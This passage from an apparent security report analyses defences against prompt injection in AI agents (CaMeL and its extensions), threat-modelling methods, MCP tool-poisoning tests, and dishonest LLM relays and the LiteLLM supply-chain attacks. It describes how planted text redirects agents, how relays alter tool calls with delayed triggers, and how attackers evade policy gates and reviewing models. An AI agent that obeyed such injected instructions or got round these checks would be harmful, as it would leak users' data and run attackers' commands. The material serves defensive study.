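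Everything a model reads can affect everything it writes, so the only safe label for its output is the combination of all its input labels. Tracking labels through a single model would be simpler, but soon every value would carry every label. CaMeL avoids this by tracking labels through a program, where variables stay separate.

The trusted computing base still contains the interpreter, the policies and the user's request. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) object to trusting the user's request, because an attacker can trick an employee into giving the assistant a harmful prompt.

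### What it prevents and what it costs

In Ma and colleagues' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut attack success from 50.4% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell from 63.2% to 28.1%. With GPT-5.4-mini, that share fell from 77.2% to 52.6%. Tallam and Miller cite a higher completion rate for CaMeL, 67%, so the drop in completed tasks seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

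CaMeL is also slow and expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured averages of 165 and 105 seconds per task on two models, and puts the slowdown at one to two orders of magnitude. People also have to write and update the policies. If the policies ask for approval too often, users may start approving everything, which makes consent a weak boundary.

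### Extensions in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. They applied CaMeL to each of three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. Text planted in the database caused the system to also email the applicants' details to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as the user's instruction.

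Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They ran 949 attacks against it on each of five models, with data policies switched off. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
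| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection, so the zeros in the last column are weak evidence for multi-CaMeL by themselves. Its design is a better reason to trust it, because an injected instruction has no way to get into another agent's plan.

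That reasoning relies on the interpreter tracking every dependency. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, identifies a kind of dependency that CaMeL's interpreter misses. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a stranger's email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though the stranger determined its value by leaving the word out. Multi-CaMeL has the same gap because it uses the same interpreter.

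CaMeL checks each tool call as it is made, so a long job can fail at its last step because an approval is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it can detect the missing approval and have the privileged model rewrite the plan.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Attackers couldn't add steps, but they could sometimes choose which of the plan's branches ran, for example by disguising an advert as a cookie notice so that the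 agent clicked on it. Data policies do little to prevent this, because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could be based on.

### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

People use agents largely because agents can work out what to do as they go along. An agent told to "fix the failing build" has to read the error message, and perhaps a library's documentation, before it knows what to do. CaMeL's planner would have to write its program before seeing either. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the task failures under CaMeL. The NCSC's rule about privileges has a similar drawback. Its proposer acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

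Defenders of these designs accept the restriction for the sake of security. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, whose 2025 paper on secure design patterns Willison quotes, deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Ma and colleagues' results suggest why. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified the task fully, and 87.5% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. Taking instructions from whatever it reads makes an agent useful to the developer, but also lets an attacker direct it.

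The drop in task completion that these defences cause may also be shrinking. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. ROPE, a 2026 defence that also tracks where data came from, reduced it by less in Ma and colleagues' tests on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and about 47% without it, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the drop was larger, from about 37% to 25%. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

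None of this removes the difficulty with the failing build, where the right action depends on text that a stranger may have written. For such work, the company can still limit the damage a misled agent can do, starting by restricting the token that lets it delete secrets.

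## Methods for finding threats in layered AI systems

Restricting the agent's Vault token deals with one threat the company already knows about. To find the others, security teams go through a system part by part and ask what could go wrong at each. This helps them decide which powers to give the attacker in C and exposes unwritten assumptions in S.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

STRIDE starts from a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, and external entities (people or systems outside the team's control). The team marks the trust boundaries and asks six questions, one for each letter of the name. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed the method at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a guide from the security firm Bishop Fox.

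| Category | Meaning | Example on the coding-agent path |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | The relay passes off a cheaper model's answer as the work of the model the company ordered |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | The relay changes the library named in a tool call |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | The relay denies the change, and nobody else has kept the provider's answer |
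| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone with no right to it | The gateway's log stores a password from a file the agent read |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Runaway requests use up the company's credit with the relay |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger's bug report gets the agent to delete a secret |

In a common version of the method, the type of element determines which questions the team asks. The team asks all six about a process, but only those on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service about a data flow, and only those on spoofing and repudiation about an external entity. If the company draws the relay as an external entity, it will ask about tampering only on the connections to and from the relay, which TLS seems to prevent. If it draws the relay as a process, it also has to ask what the operator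 could do to the plaintext inside.

### Attack trees

An attack tree works backwards from something an attacker wants. The goal is the root, and the steps that would achieve it branch out below. At an OR node any one of the steps is enough, while an AND node needs all of them. If the goal M is to get a malicious library onto the developer's machine, a small tree for the coding-agent path is

M = P OR (A AND (R OR (B AND F))).

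P means that the package proxy supplies a malicious file when the agent asks for a legitimate library. A means that nobody stops the agent from running a command that names a malicious library. That command can come from the relay (R), or from a poisoned bug report that the agent reads (B) and the model follows (F).

The tree makes it easier to compare defences. If the provider signed its answers and the agent checked the signatures, R would no longer work, but the other routes would stay open. Careful approval of every installation would remove A and close both the relay's route and the bug report's route. It wouldn't remove P, because the developer would be approving a legitimate command. A team can also estimate what each step would cost the attacker. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option.

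An attack tree leaves out harm that nobody intended. For example, the model may have picked the unexplained library without an attacker's influence, and the developer has to investigate that possibility too.

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) traces concrete scenarios through five zones before building attack trees: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. In the last phase, the analyst considers what happens if each control fails and checks whether a single session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, as the developer's session does. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

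### MAESTRO

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides an AI system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The table places the parts of the coding-agent path in these layers, mostly following a later playbook, Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*.

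| Layer | On the coding-agent path | One of MAESTRO's threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The provider's model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Bug reports, stored memories | Tampering with data in storage or in transit |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The coding agent, the MCP server | Malicious code in a library the framework uses |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The developer's machine, company servers | An attacker moving from one machine to others |
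| 5. Evaluation and observability | The gateway's log | Secrets leaking through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Vault, access rules | An attacker taking over an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, outside services, other agents | A malicious agent posing as a legitimate one |

Layer 6 cuts across the others, since each of them needs security controls. The process has six steps:

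1. Divide the system into the seven layers.
2. Identify the threats in each layer, adapting MAESTRO's lists to the system.
3. Look for threats that involve several layers.
4. Rate each threat by likelihood and impact.
5. Plan mitigations for the most serious.
6. Put them in place, then keep monitoring and updating the threat model.

The playbook expands this to ten phases. It adds separate analyses of attackers, trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data. It also adds a check of whether the source code contains the planned mitigations, and a record of the remaining risks.

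The relay doesn't fit into any single layer, because the playbook puts model APIs in layer 1, networking in layer 4 and third-party services in layer 7, and a relay is all of these. Even MAESTRO's supporters find some flaws hard to place. Bishop Fox describes a flight-booking agent with too much access to the company's approval data, and assigns the problem to layer 6 in one passage and layer 4 in another. This ambiguity does little harm if the layers serve as a checklist, but it makes counts of threats per layer unreliable.

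### What the two methods find on the coding-agent path

The next table applies STRIDE to each element separately, and MAESTRO first to each layer and then across layers.

| Threat | STRIDE | MAESTRO | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relay changes a tool call | Tampering | Layer 2 | Both |
| A password leaks through the gateway's log | Information disclosure | Layer 5 | Both |
| A bug report gets the agent to delete a secret at once | Elevation of privilege | Layer 7, tool misuse | Both |
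| The relay substitutes a cheaper model | Spoofing | No close match | STRIDE |
| The relay denies having changed a tool call | Repudiation | Lists only denials by agents | STRIDE |
| The model has a hidden trigger from training | Missed unless the diagram includes training | Layer 1 | MAESTRO |
| Someone rigs the benchmark the company uses to choose a model | Missed unless the diagram includes evaluation | Layer 5 | MAESTRO |
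| A bug report plants a false memory, and weeks later the agent deletes a secret because of it | Each step looks normal | Layers 2, 3 and 6 | Only across layers |
| A malicious library steals the gateway key, and the thief's requests appear in the log as the developer's | Finds the steps but not the chain | Layers 3, 4 and 5 | Only across layers |

Another team might fill in some cells differently, because both methods depend on what the analyst draws and thinks of. The false memory is hard to find because no part of the system malfunctions. The agent is supposed to store notes and read them later, and the developer's credentials permit the deletion. MAESTRO's third step is to look for such chains. The playbook describes seven common patterns, including the confused deputy, but the team still has to construct the chain itself.

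Theft of the gateway key in layer 3 would also weaken an investigator's evidence in layer 5, because a log that identifies the developer by that key proves only that someone had it.

### Catalogues of known attacks

A team can check its list of threats against catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains one called ATLAS. It groups techniques for attacking AI systems by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, and also lists mitigations and case studies. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 of November 2025 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques (up from 66 a month earlier), 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies.

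Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a continuing project with industry had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS by the April 2026 updates. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a threat model that cites it should give the version. Many of the newer entries concern agents, and Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14.

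Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible", for example, means that researchers have shown the technique working in a research or academic setting. The rating helps a team avoid mistaking a laboratory result for a technique criminals already use. MITRE (2026) has used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint can close several routes, as removing A does in the attack tree.

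OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has two lists for agents. The first, from February 2025, is a taxonomy of 15 threats numbered T1 to T15. The later Top 10 for Agentic Applications names these risks:

- ASI01: agent goal hijack
- ASI02: tool misuse and exploitation
- ASI03: identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05: unexpected code execution
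- ASI06: memory and context poisoning
- ASI07: insecure inter-agent communication
- ASI08: cascading failures
- ASI09: human-agent trust exploitation
- ASI10: rogue agents

A dishonest relay would probably come under ASI04, along with every other kind of supplier problem. Schneider finishes the tree first and then uses the list to label its nodes. That order seems right, because a team that starts from the ten headings may stop once each has an entry. In May 2026 OWASP also linked the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, but warned that a link "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

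### STRIDE and DREAD applied to MCP

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest published applications of STRIDE to AI tools. It divides an MCP system into five components and identifies 57 threats: ten in the host application and its client, 13 in the language model, 19 in the MCP server, ten in external data stores and tools, and five in the authorisation server. It classifies 22 of these threats as tampering, 16 as information disclosure, and only one, weak or missing logs, as repudiation. The components do not include a gateway or relay between the application and the model, so the analysis doesn't cover the riskiest hop on the coding-agent path.

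They then ranked the threats with DREAD, another Microsoft method, which rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability on scales up to ten and adds the ratings. Prompt injection scored the maximum of 50, followed by command injection (47.5), tool poisoning (46.5), remote code execution (45) and unauthenticated access (44). Tool poisoning means hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when choosing which tool to call.

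These scores should be read with some caution. Because DREAD adds its ratings, a threat that does no damage can still reach 40, the threshold for "critical". Exposed configuration files scored only 10, with zero for damage, although the paper describes such files as containing API keys and authentication tokens. Weak logs scored 15, but they may be the most important threat on the list for a company trying to prove who inserted a command. DREAD has no rating for the loss of evidence. Huang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is subjective.

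In November 2025, researchers tested tool poisoning on seven clients, the applications that connect a model to MCP servers. They connected each client to a malicious server, made an ordinary request such as adding two numbers, and recorded the result. The four attacks were attempts to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link and run a remote script.

| Client | Read files | Log activity | Phishing link | Remote script |
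|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

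Five of the 28 attacks succeeded fully and seven partly. The results don't quite support the paper's claim that Claude Desktop and Cline are the most secure clients. The logging attack partly succeeded on Claude Desktop, although the paper says no attack on it succeeded, and Cline ran the remote script, which Continue refused to run.

The paper also concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The test can't establish this, since the clients didn't all use the same model and several attacks failed only because the model refused. The clients have all had a year of updates since then, so the results are more useful as evidence that tool poisoning works than for choosing a client today.

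### Whether threat modelling finds real flaws

A good test of a method would give several teams the same system with known flaws and measure each team's recall (the share of the real flaws it found) and precision (the share of its reported threats that were real). There is little evidence of this kind for AI systems, and most available results measure something else.

The client tests show that one highly ranked threat was real, but not that the ranking was right, since nobody tested the threats at the bottom. *STRIDE-AI*, a 2026 paper that adapts STRIDE to generative AI, reports cutting the success rate of attacks on one chatbot from 80% to 15%. That drop reflects the fixes as well as the method that suggested them, and a team using ordinary STRIDE might have chosen the same ones.

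Most evidence on using language models for threat modelling concerns scale. *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) cites an account by Amazon and the travel company TUI of using models to help more than 100 teams with threat modelling. In a Cloud Security Alliance publication, one of TITO's builders describes the tool, which automatically applies MAESTRO to real agents' code. Neither the number of teams nor the builder's examples show how many flaws the tools miss.

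The MAESTRO playbook can also run as an interactive agent inside Claude Code. A person describes the system, and the agent identifies threats and proposes mitigations. Agentic Threat Modeling warns that everything the person enters goes to Anthropic's API. If the developer's company used this agent over the coding-agent path, the relay could read the list of weaknesses it finds in the company's system.

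Threats that develop slowly are harder to measure. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, such as the false memory. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the finding of no benchmark depends less on one person's classifications.

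### Do agents need new methods?

Bishop Fox argues that parts of an AI system don't have fixed roles. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and a trusted insider for one process may be a malicious outsider for another. This is a problem for STRIDE, because an element's type determines which questions the team asks. Huang adds that STRIDE doesn't cover problems such as poisoned training data or the interaction of several agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) similarly argues that MCP needs a "fundamentally different threat model" because existing frameworks assume components behave predictably.

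The other side thinks the old methods still work. Shostack + Associates, a consultancy that teaches threat modelling, organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. None of them depends on components behaving predictably. On this view, a team can draw the model as an untrusted process and put a trust boundary between its output and the tools. Every tool call then crosses the boundary, and the team must ask who could have influenced it and whose authority it uses. Those questions are enough to find the attack in which a bug report causes a secret to be deleted.

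The critics' examples partly support this reply. Bishop Fox accepts that STRIDE is enough when the booking agent only looks things up in an internal database. In the more complicated version, it notes that the agent's excessive access to approvals is also a tampering threat under STRIDE. Huang, Huang and colleagues classify poisoned training data as tampering. The Coalition for Secure AI classifies 19 of its 34 numbered threats as conventional, eight as known threats that take a different form in MCP, and seven as specific to MCP. It includes identity spoofing among those seven, although spoofing is STRIDE's first category.

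Schneider raises a stronger objection to STRIDE, based on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user clicking on anything. The email input, document retrieval, model and tools can each pass a separate check because the attack uses all of them as designed. Schneider concludes that STRIDE misses such an attack when applied to each component but finds it when applied to the whole attack path. The objection is therefore more to a common way of using STRIDE than to its categories.

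Chu also uses seven layers, but they differ from MAESTRO's and include separate layers for memory and tool execution. Chu's theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack localised at another gives a theoretical reason to look beyond single components. The theorem doesn't rule out catching an attack that passes through several layers. For example, a check on tool calls can stop a deletion prompted by a false memory, even though the false memory entered at another layer.

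So there is a strong case for following data through the whole system and across sessions, but a fairly weak one for new categories. MAESTRO's lists are still useful because a team can use them to check for parts it may forget to draw, such as training, evaluation and memory. They also cover agents that pursue the wrong goal without any attacker, which a method built around attackers can easily miss. Neither approach helps with a component that nobody thought to include, such as the package service that let OpenAI's test agents communicate.

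On the coding-agent path, the company should draw the relay and the model as two separate untrusted processes. A single box labelled "AI provider" would hide the possibility that the model works as intended but the relay changes its answer.

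## Malicious, compromised and merely altered intermediaries

Suppose the company's threat model treats the relay as an untrusted process, and the company then finds that a tool call changed on its way through. The operator may be attacking customers, or an outsider may have taken over an honest operator's software. Someone may have left a gateway open by mistake, or the relay may have made a change the customer had agreed to. In all four cases, the agent receives well-formed text over a valid TLS connection.

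The cases differ in which security goals they violate. The two that matter most here are integrity (nobody alters a message without permission) and confidentiality (nobody reads it without permission).

| Case | Example | Goal violated |
|---|---|---|
| The operator attacks | A relay inserts a malicious library into a tool call, or uses a password it has read | Integrity in the first example, confidentiality in the second |
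| An outsider takes over an honest operator's software | A gateway installs a poisoned update that steals keys | Confidentiality, and integrity if the attacker also alters traffic |
| Careless configuration | A gateway accepts a default key that anyone can look up | None until someone uses the opening |
| Disclosed change | A relay converts formats, or switches to a fallback model the customer accepted | None, if the goal allows for the change |

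The last row depends on the wording of the goal. Let *r* be the provider's answer, *r̃* the answer the agent receives, and T the set of changes the customer has accepted. "The answer arrives unaltered" means *r̃* = *r*, so a relay that converts formats violates it on every request. "The relay makes only agreed changes" means *r̃* = *t*(*r*) for some *t* in T. Most customers presumably want the second goal, but they would need to see *r* to check it. An agreement to allow fallback must also list the models that may answer, because switching to a model the customer hasn't agreed to is model substitution.

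Changes made without malice can also cause verification errors. OpenAI encrypts some items in a conversation and ties them to the organisation whose key created them. In February 2026, LiteLLM gateways that spread requests across several organisations' keys got errors stating that this content "could not be verified", although nobody had tampered with it. In July, a faulty conversion raised no error. For six days, two versions of LiteLLM rearranged Claude Code's requests to Amazon Bedrock in a way that stopped the provider from reusing text it had already processed. The answers were still correct, and customers could see the fault only in the reuse rate and in a daily bill two to three times as high.

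### Bait for dishonest relays

To look for malicious operators, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method from the full paper. The researchers registered an account with each relay and sent a coding agent's traffic through it from a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands could do no damage. The agent worked on realistic tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and changing files. The sandbox executed every tool call that came back and recorded network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed anything suspicious.

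The researchers also baited the traffic with credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts that they owned and monitored, and with the private key to a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether. Nobody else had a reason to use these credentials, so later activity on an account meant someone had copied them from the traffic. Amazon's records of that activity are much better evidence than a relay's own log, because the relay can't edit them.

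One paid relay and eight free ones replaced a command or package in a tool call with one an attacker controlled. Seventeen free relays led to use of the AWS bait, and one free relay led to the theft of the Ether, worth less than $50. Two of the nine relays that altered tool calls did so only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other altered them only in Rust or Go projects where the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A customer who tried either relay for ten minutes would probably have found nothing wrong, and the researchers may have missed relays with other triggers.

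The figures don't show that paid relays are safer. One in 28 paid relays is 3.6% and eight in 400 free ones is 2%, but with so few paid relays, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid relays misused the AWS bait, but if paid relays did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time. The sample comes mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and excludes enterprise services. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM.

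The figures are also not an exact count of dishonest operators. A request can pass through several relays, and one further along the path could have altered the tool call or copied the key. Some of the nine may therefore be honest resellers with a dishonest supplier. But a relay that copied the bait and never used it would have gone undetected.

### Two decoys

Liu and colleagues also studied how honest relays can end up routing traffic through third parties. In the first study, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where relay operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell whether a relay operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain had picked up the key.

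The second study set up decoy relays with weak security on 20 internet domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Relay operators or others then built the decoys into working paths, which brought in strangers' traffic. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a dishonest owner of the decoys could have run commands on the users' machines without any elaborate trigger.

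The decoys were misconfigured on purpose, but many real gateways are misconfigured through carelessness. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. The usual worry is that strangers will run up the owner's bill. The decoys suggest that a company's open gateway could also end up relaying requests from people who have never heard of the company.

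A careless configuration can also violate confidentiality without any attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a fault in how it logged guardrails, the filters that a gateway applies to requests. If a company's custom guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include the caller's key in plaintext, visible to anyone with access to the company's monitoring system.

### Defences on the developer's machine

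If the developer can't tell a good relay from a bad one, the remaining option is to check each tool call as it arrives. Liu and colleagues tested three defences of this kind. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. An append-only log records each request and answer, and the software can add entries but not change them. The table gives the results that Crosley reports for the first two defences, which were tested on cases generated by the researchers' scripts.

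| Defence | Command replaced | Package name replaced | Alteration with a trigger | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |

The gate's perfect score holds only while the attacker doesn't know about the gate. In a simple adaptive test, the attacker got past it every time by delivering the harmful code from an approved source or through a local script run by a harmless-looking command. The gate checks where code comes from but can't check what it does. Prompt-injection defences showed the same drop in performance when researchers replaced fixed attacks with adaptive ones.

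Screening misses many altered commands because it has no original to compare them with, and a command that installs the wrong package looks almost the same as one that installs the right package. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of replaced commands and almost none of the replaced package names.

The log records only what reached the developer's machine, and it doesn't block anything. If a relay copies a password and passes the traffic on unchanged, the log looks normal. But if a relay later turns out to be dishonest, an investigator can use the log to work out which sessions went through it and which credentials those sessions exposed.

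Fu and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks and got much lower figures. They altered tool calls on the way to four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) using 400 malicious samples on each of three programming tasks. None of the agents' own protections stopped any of the altered calls, even in their more cautious modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the relay inserts its tool call after the model has answered. Some agents have a second model review risky calls, but the request for a review goes through the same relay.

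On Claude Code, an allowlist of domains and packages stopped 31% to 44% of the altered calls, depending on how the relay disguised them. Part of the difference from Liu and colleagues' 100% must come from the choice of attacks, because in 123 of the 400 samples the tool call writes or edits a file, which may not involve any domain or package. A reviewing model did somewhat better when the agent contacted it directly instead of through the relay, stopping 39% to 64%. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of what the allowlist blocked and 9% to 53% of what the reviewing models blocked.

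Developers are unlikely to notice the attack from the agent's work, because in most cases the agent would still fix the failing build. Across four models, altering one call per run lowered Claude Code's task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve the problem and defences must also suit the incentives of users, relays and providers. Checking that a tool call is the one the provider sent would require something the relay can't produce by itself, such as a provider's signature or proof that the relay runs in protected hardware, as Xie and colleagues propose.

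### Attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

An honest operator can run a harmful intermediary without knowing it. LiteLLM is the best-documented example, partly because its maintainers have published detailed accounts of their failures.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two poisoned versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python software is installed. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Accounts of the cause differ. Help Net Security attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. Crosley traces it to a PyPI publishing token stolen through an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy. The maintainers, who are in a better position to know, also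 point to Trivy.

The malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other servers, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch, which first reported the packages to PyPI, saw someone close the public warning on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code, under the project owner's name after hundreds of automated accounts had flooded the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very likely controlled the owner's account, so for a while messages from that account were not evidence of what the owner thought.

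In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that malicious releases, presumably the ones from March, may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

The attacks Microsoft described that month targeted gateways that companies were already running. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines cases in which attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. These attacks required a flaw in the running software or its set-up, but no tampering with a release.

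LiteLLM had several such flaws in 2026. On the day Microsoft published its account, the project disclosed one that let any user with a valid gateway key make the gateway send its own provider keys to a server the user chose. The gateway checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped nested fields. Crosley notes that fixed versions had been available since 9 August. In September Shriki described two more flaws. One let an attacker open a session on the gateway's MCP endpoint with a made-up token, and the other let a logged-in user take full control of the host machine. A company with an unpatched gateway couldn't assume that only its own staff had used it, even if nobody had tampered with the software.

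### The release of 21 October

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and saw that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker control of all of the project's repositories.

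The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) provides outside support for this, finding that such jobs had run in the project's repository 11 days before the release, which matches the maintainers' date.

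Normally an authorised engineer has to start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office has to approve it. Earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish more often. The attacker tried to get a change to the release process approved in the usual way. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pointed the process at a malicious repository. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

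LiteLLM's automated release pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The team noticed shortly before 13:00, froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

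On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later account suggests that the controls weren't independent. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the approval rule, and they think the attacker used the engineers' tokens only to attract less attention. They also warn that some of the team's early updates were wrong, so the account of 23 October is the better one to cite.

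### A valid signature on a malicious release

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, and published version 1.83.0 from it on 30 March. The maintainers hoped users could be confident that releases were "safe and from us". The October release came from LiteLLM's pipeline but wasn't safe.

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file was signed with a particular key and hasn't changed since. Its value as evidence of safety depends on the attacker. Let E be a valid LiteLLM signature and H the hypothesis that the release is safe. If the attacker can upload files to PyPI but can't reach the pipeline or its signing key, a malicious release will almost never have a valid signature, so the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) is large. If the attacker controls the pipeline, malicious releases get valid signatures too, and the ratio falls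 to about one. The signature on version 1.107.0 was still strong evidence of where the release was built.

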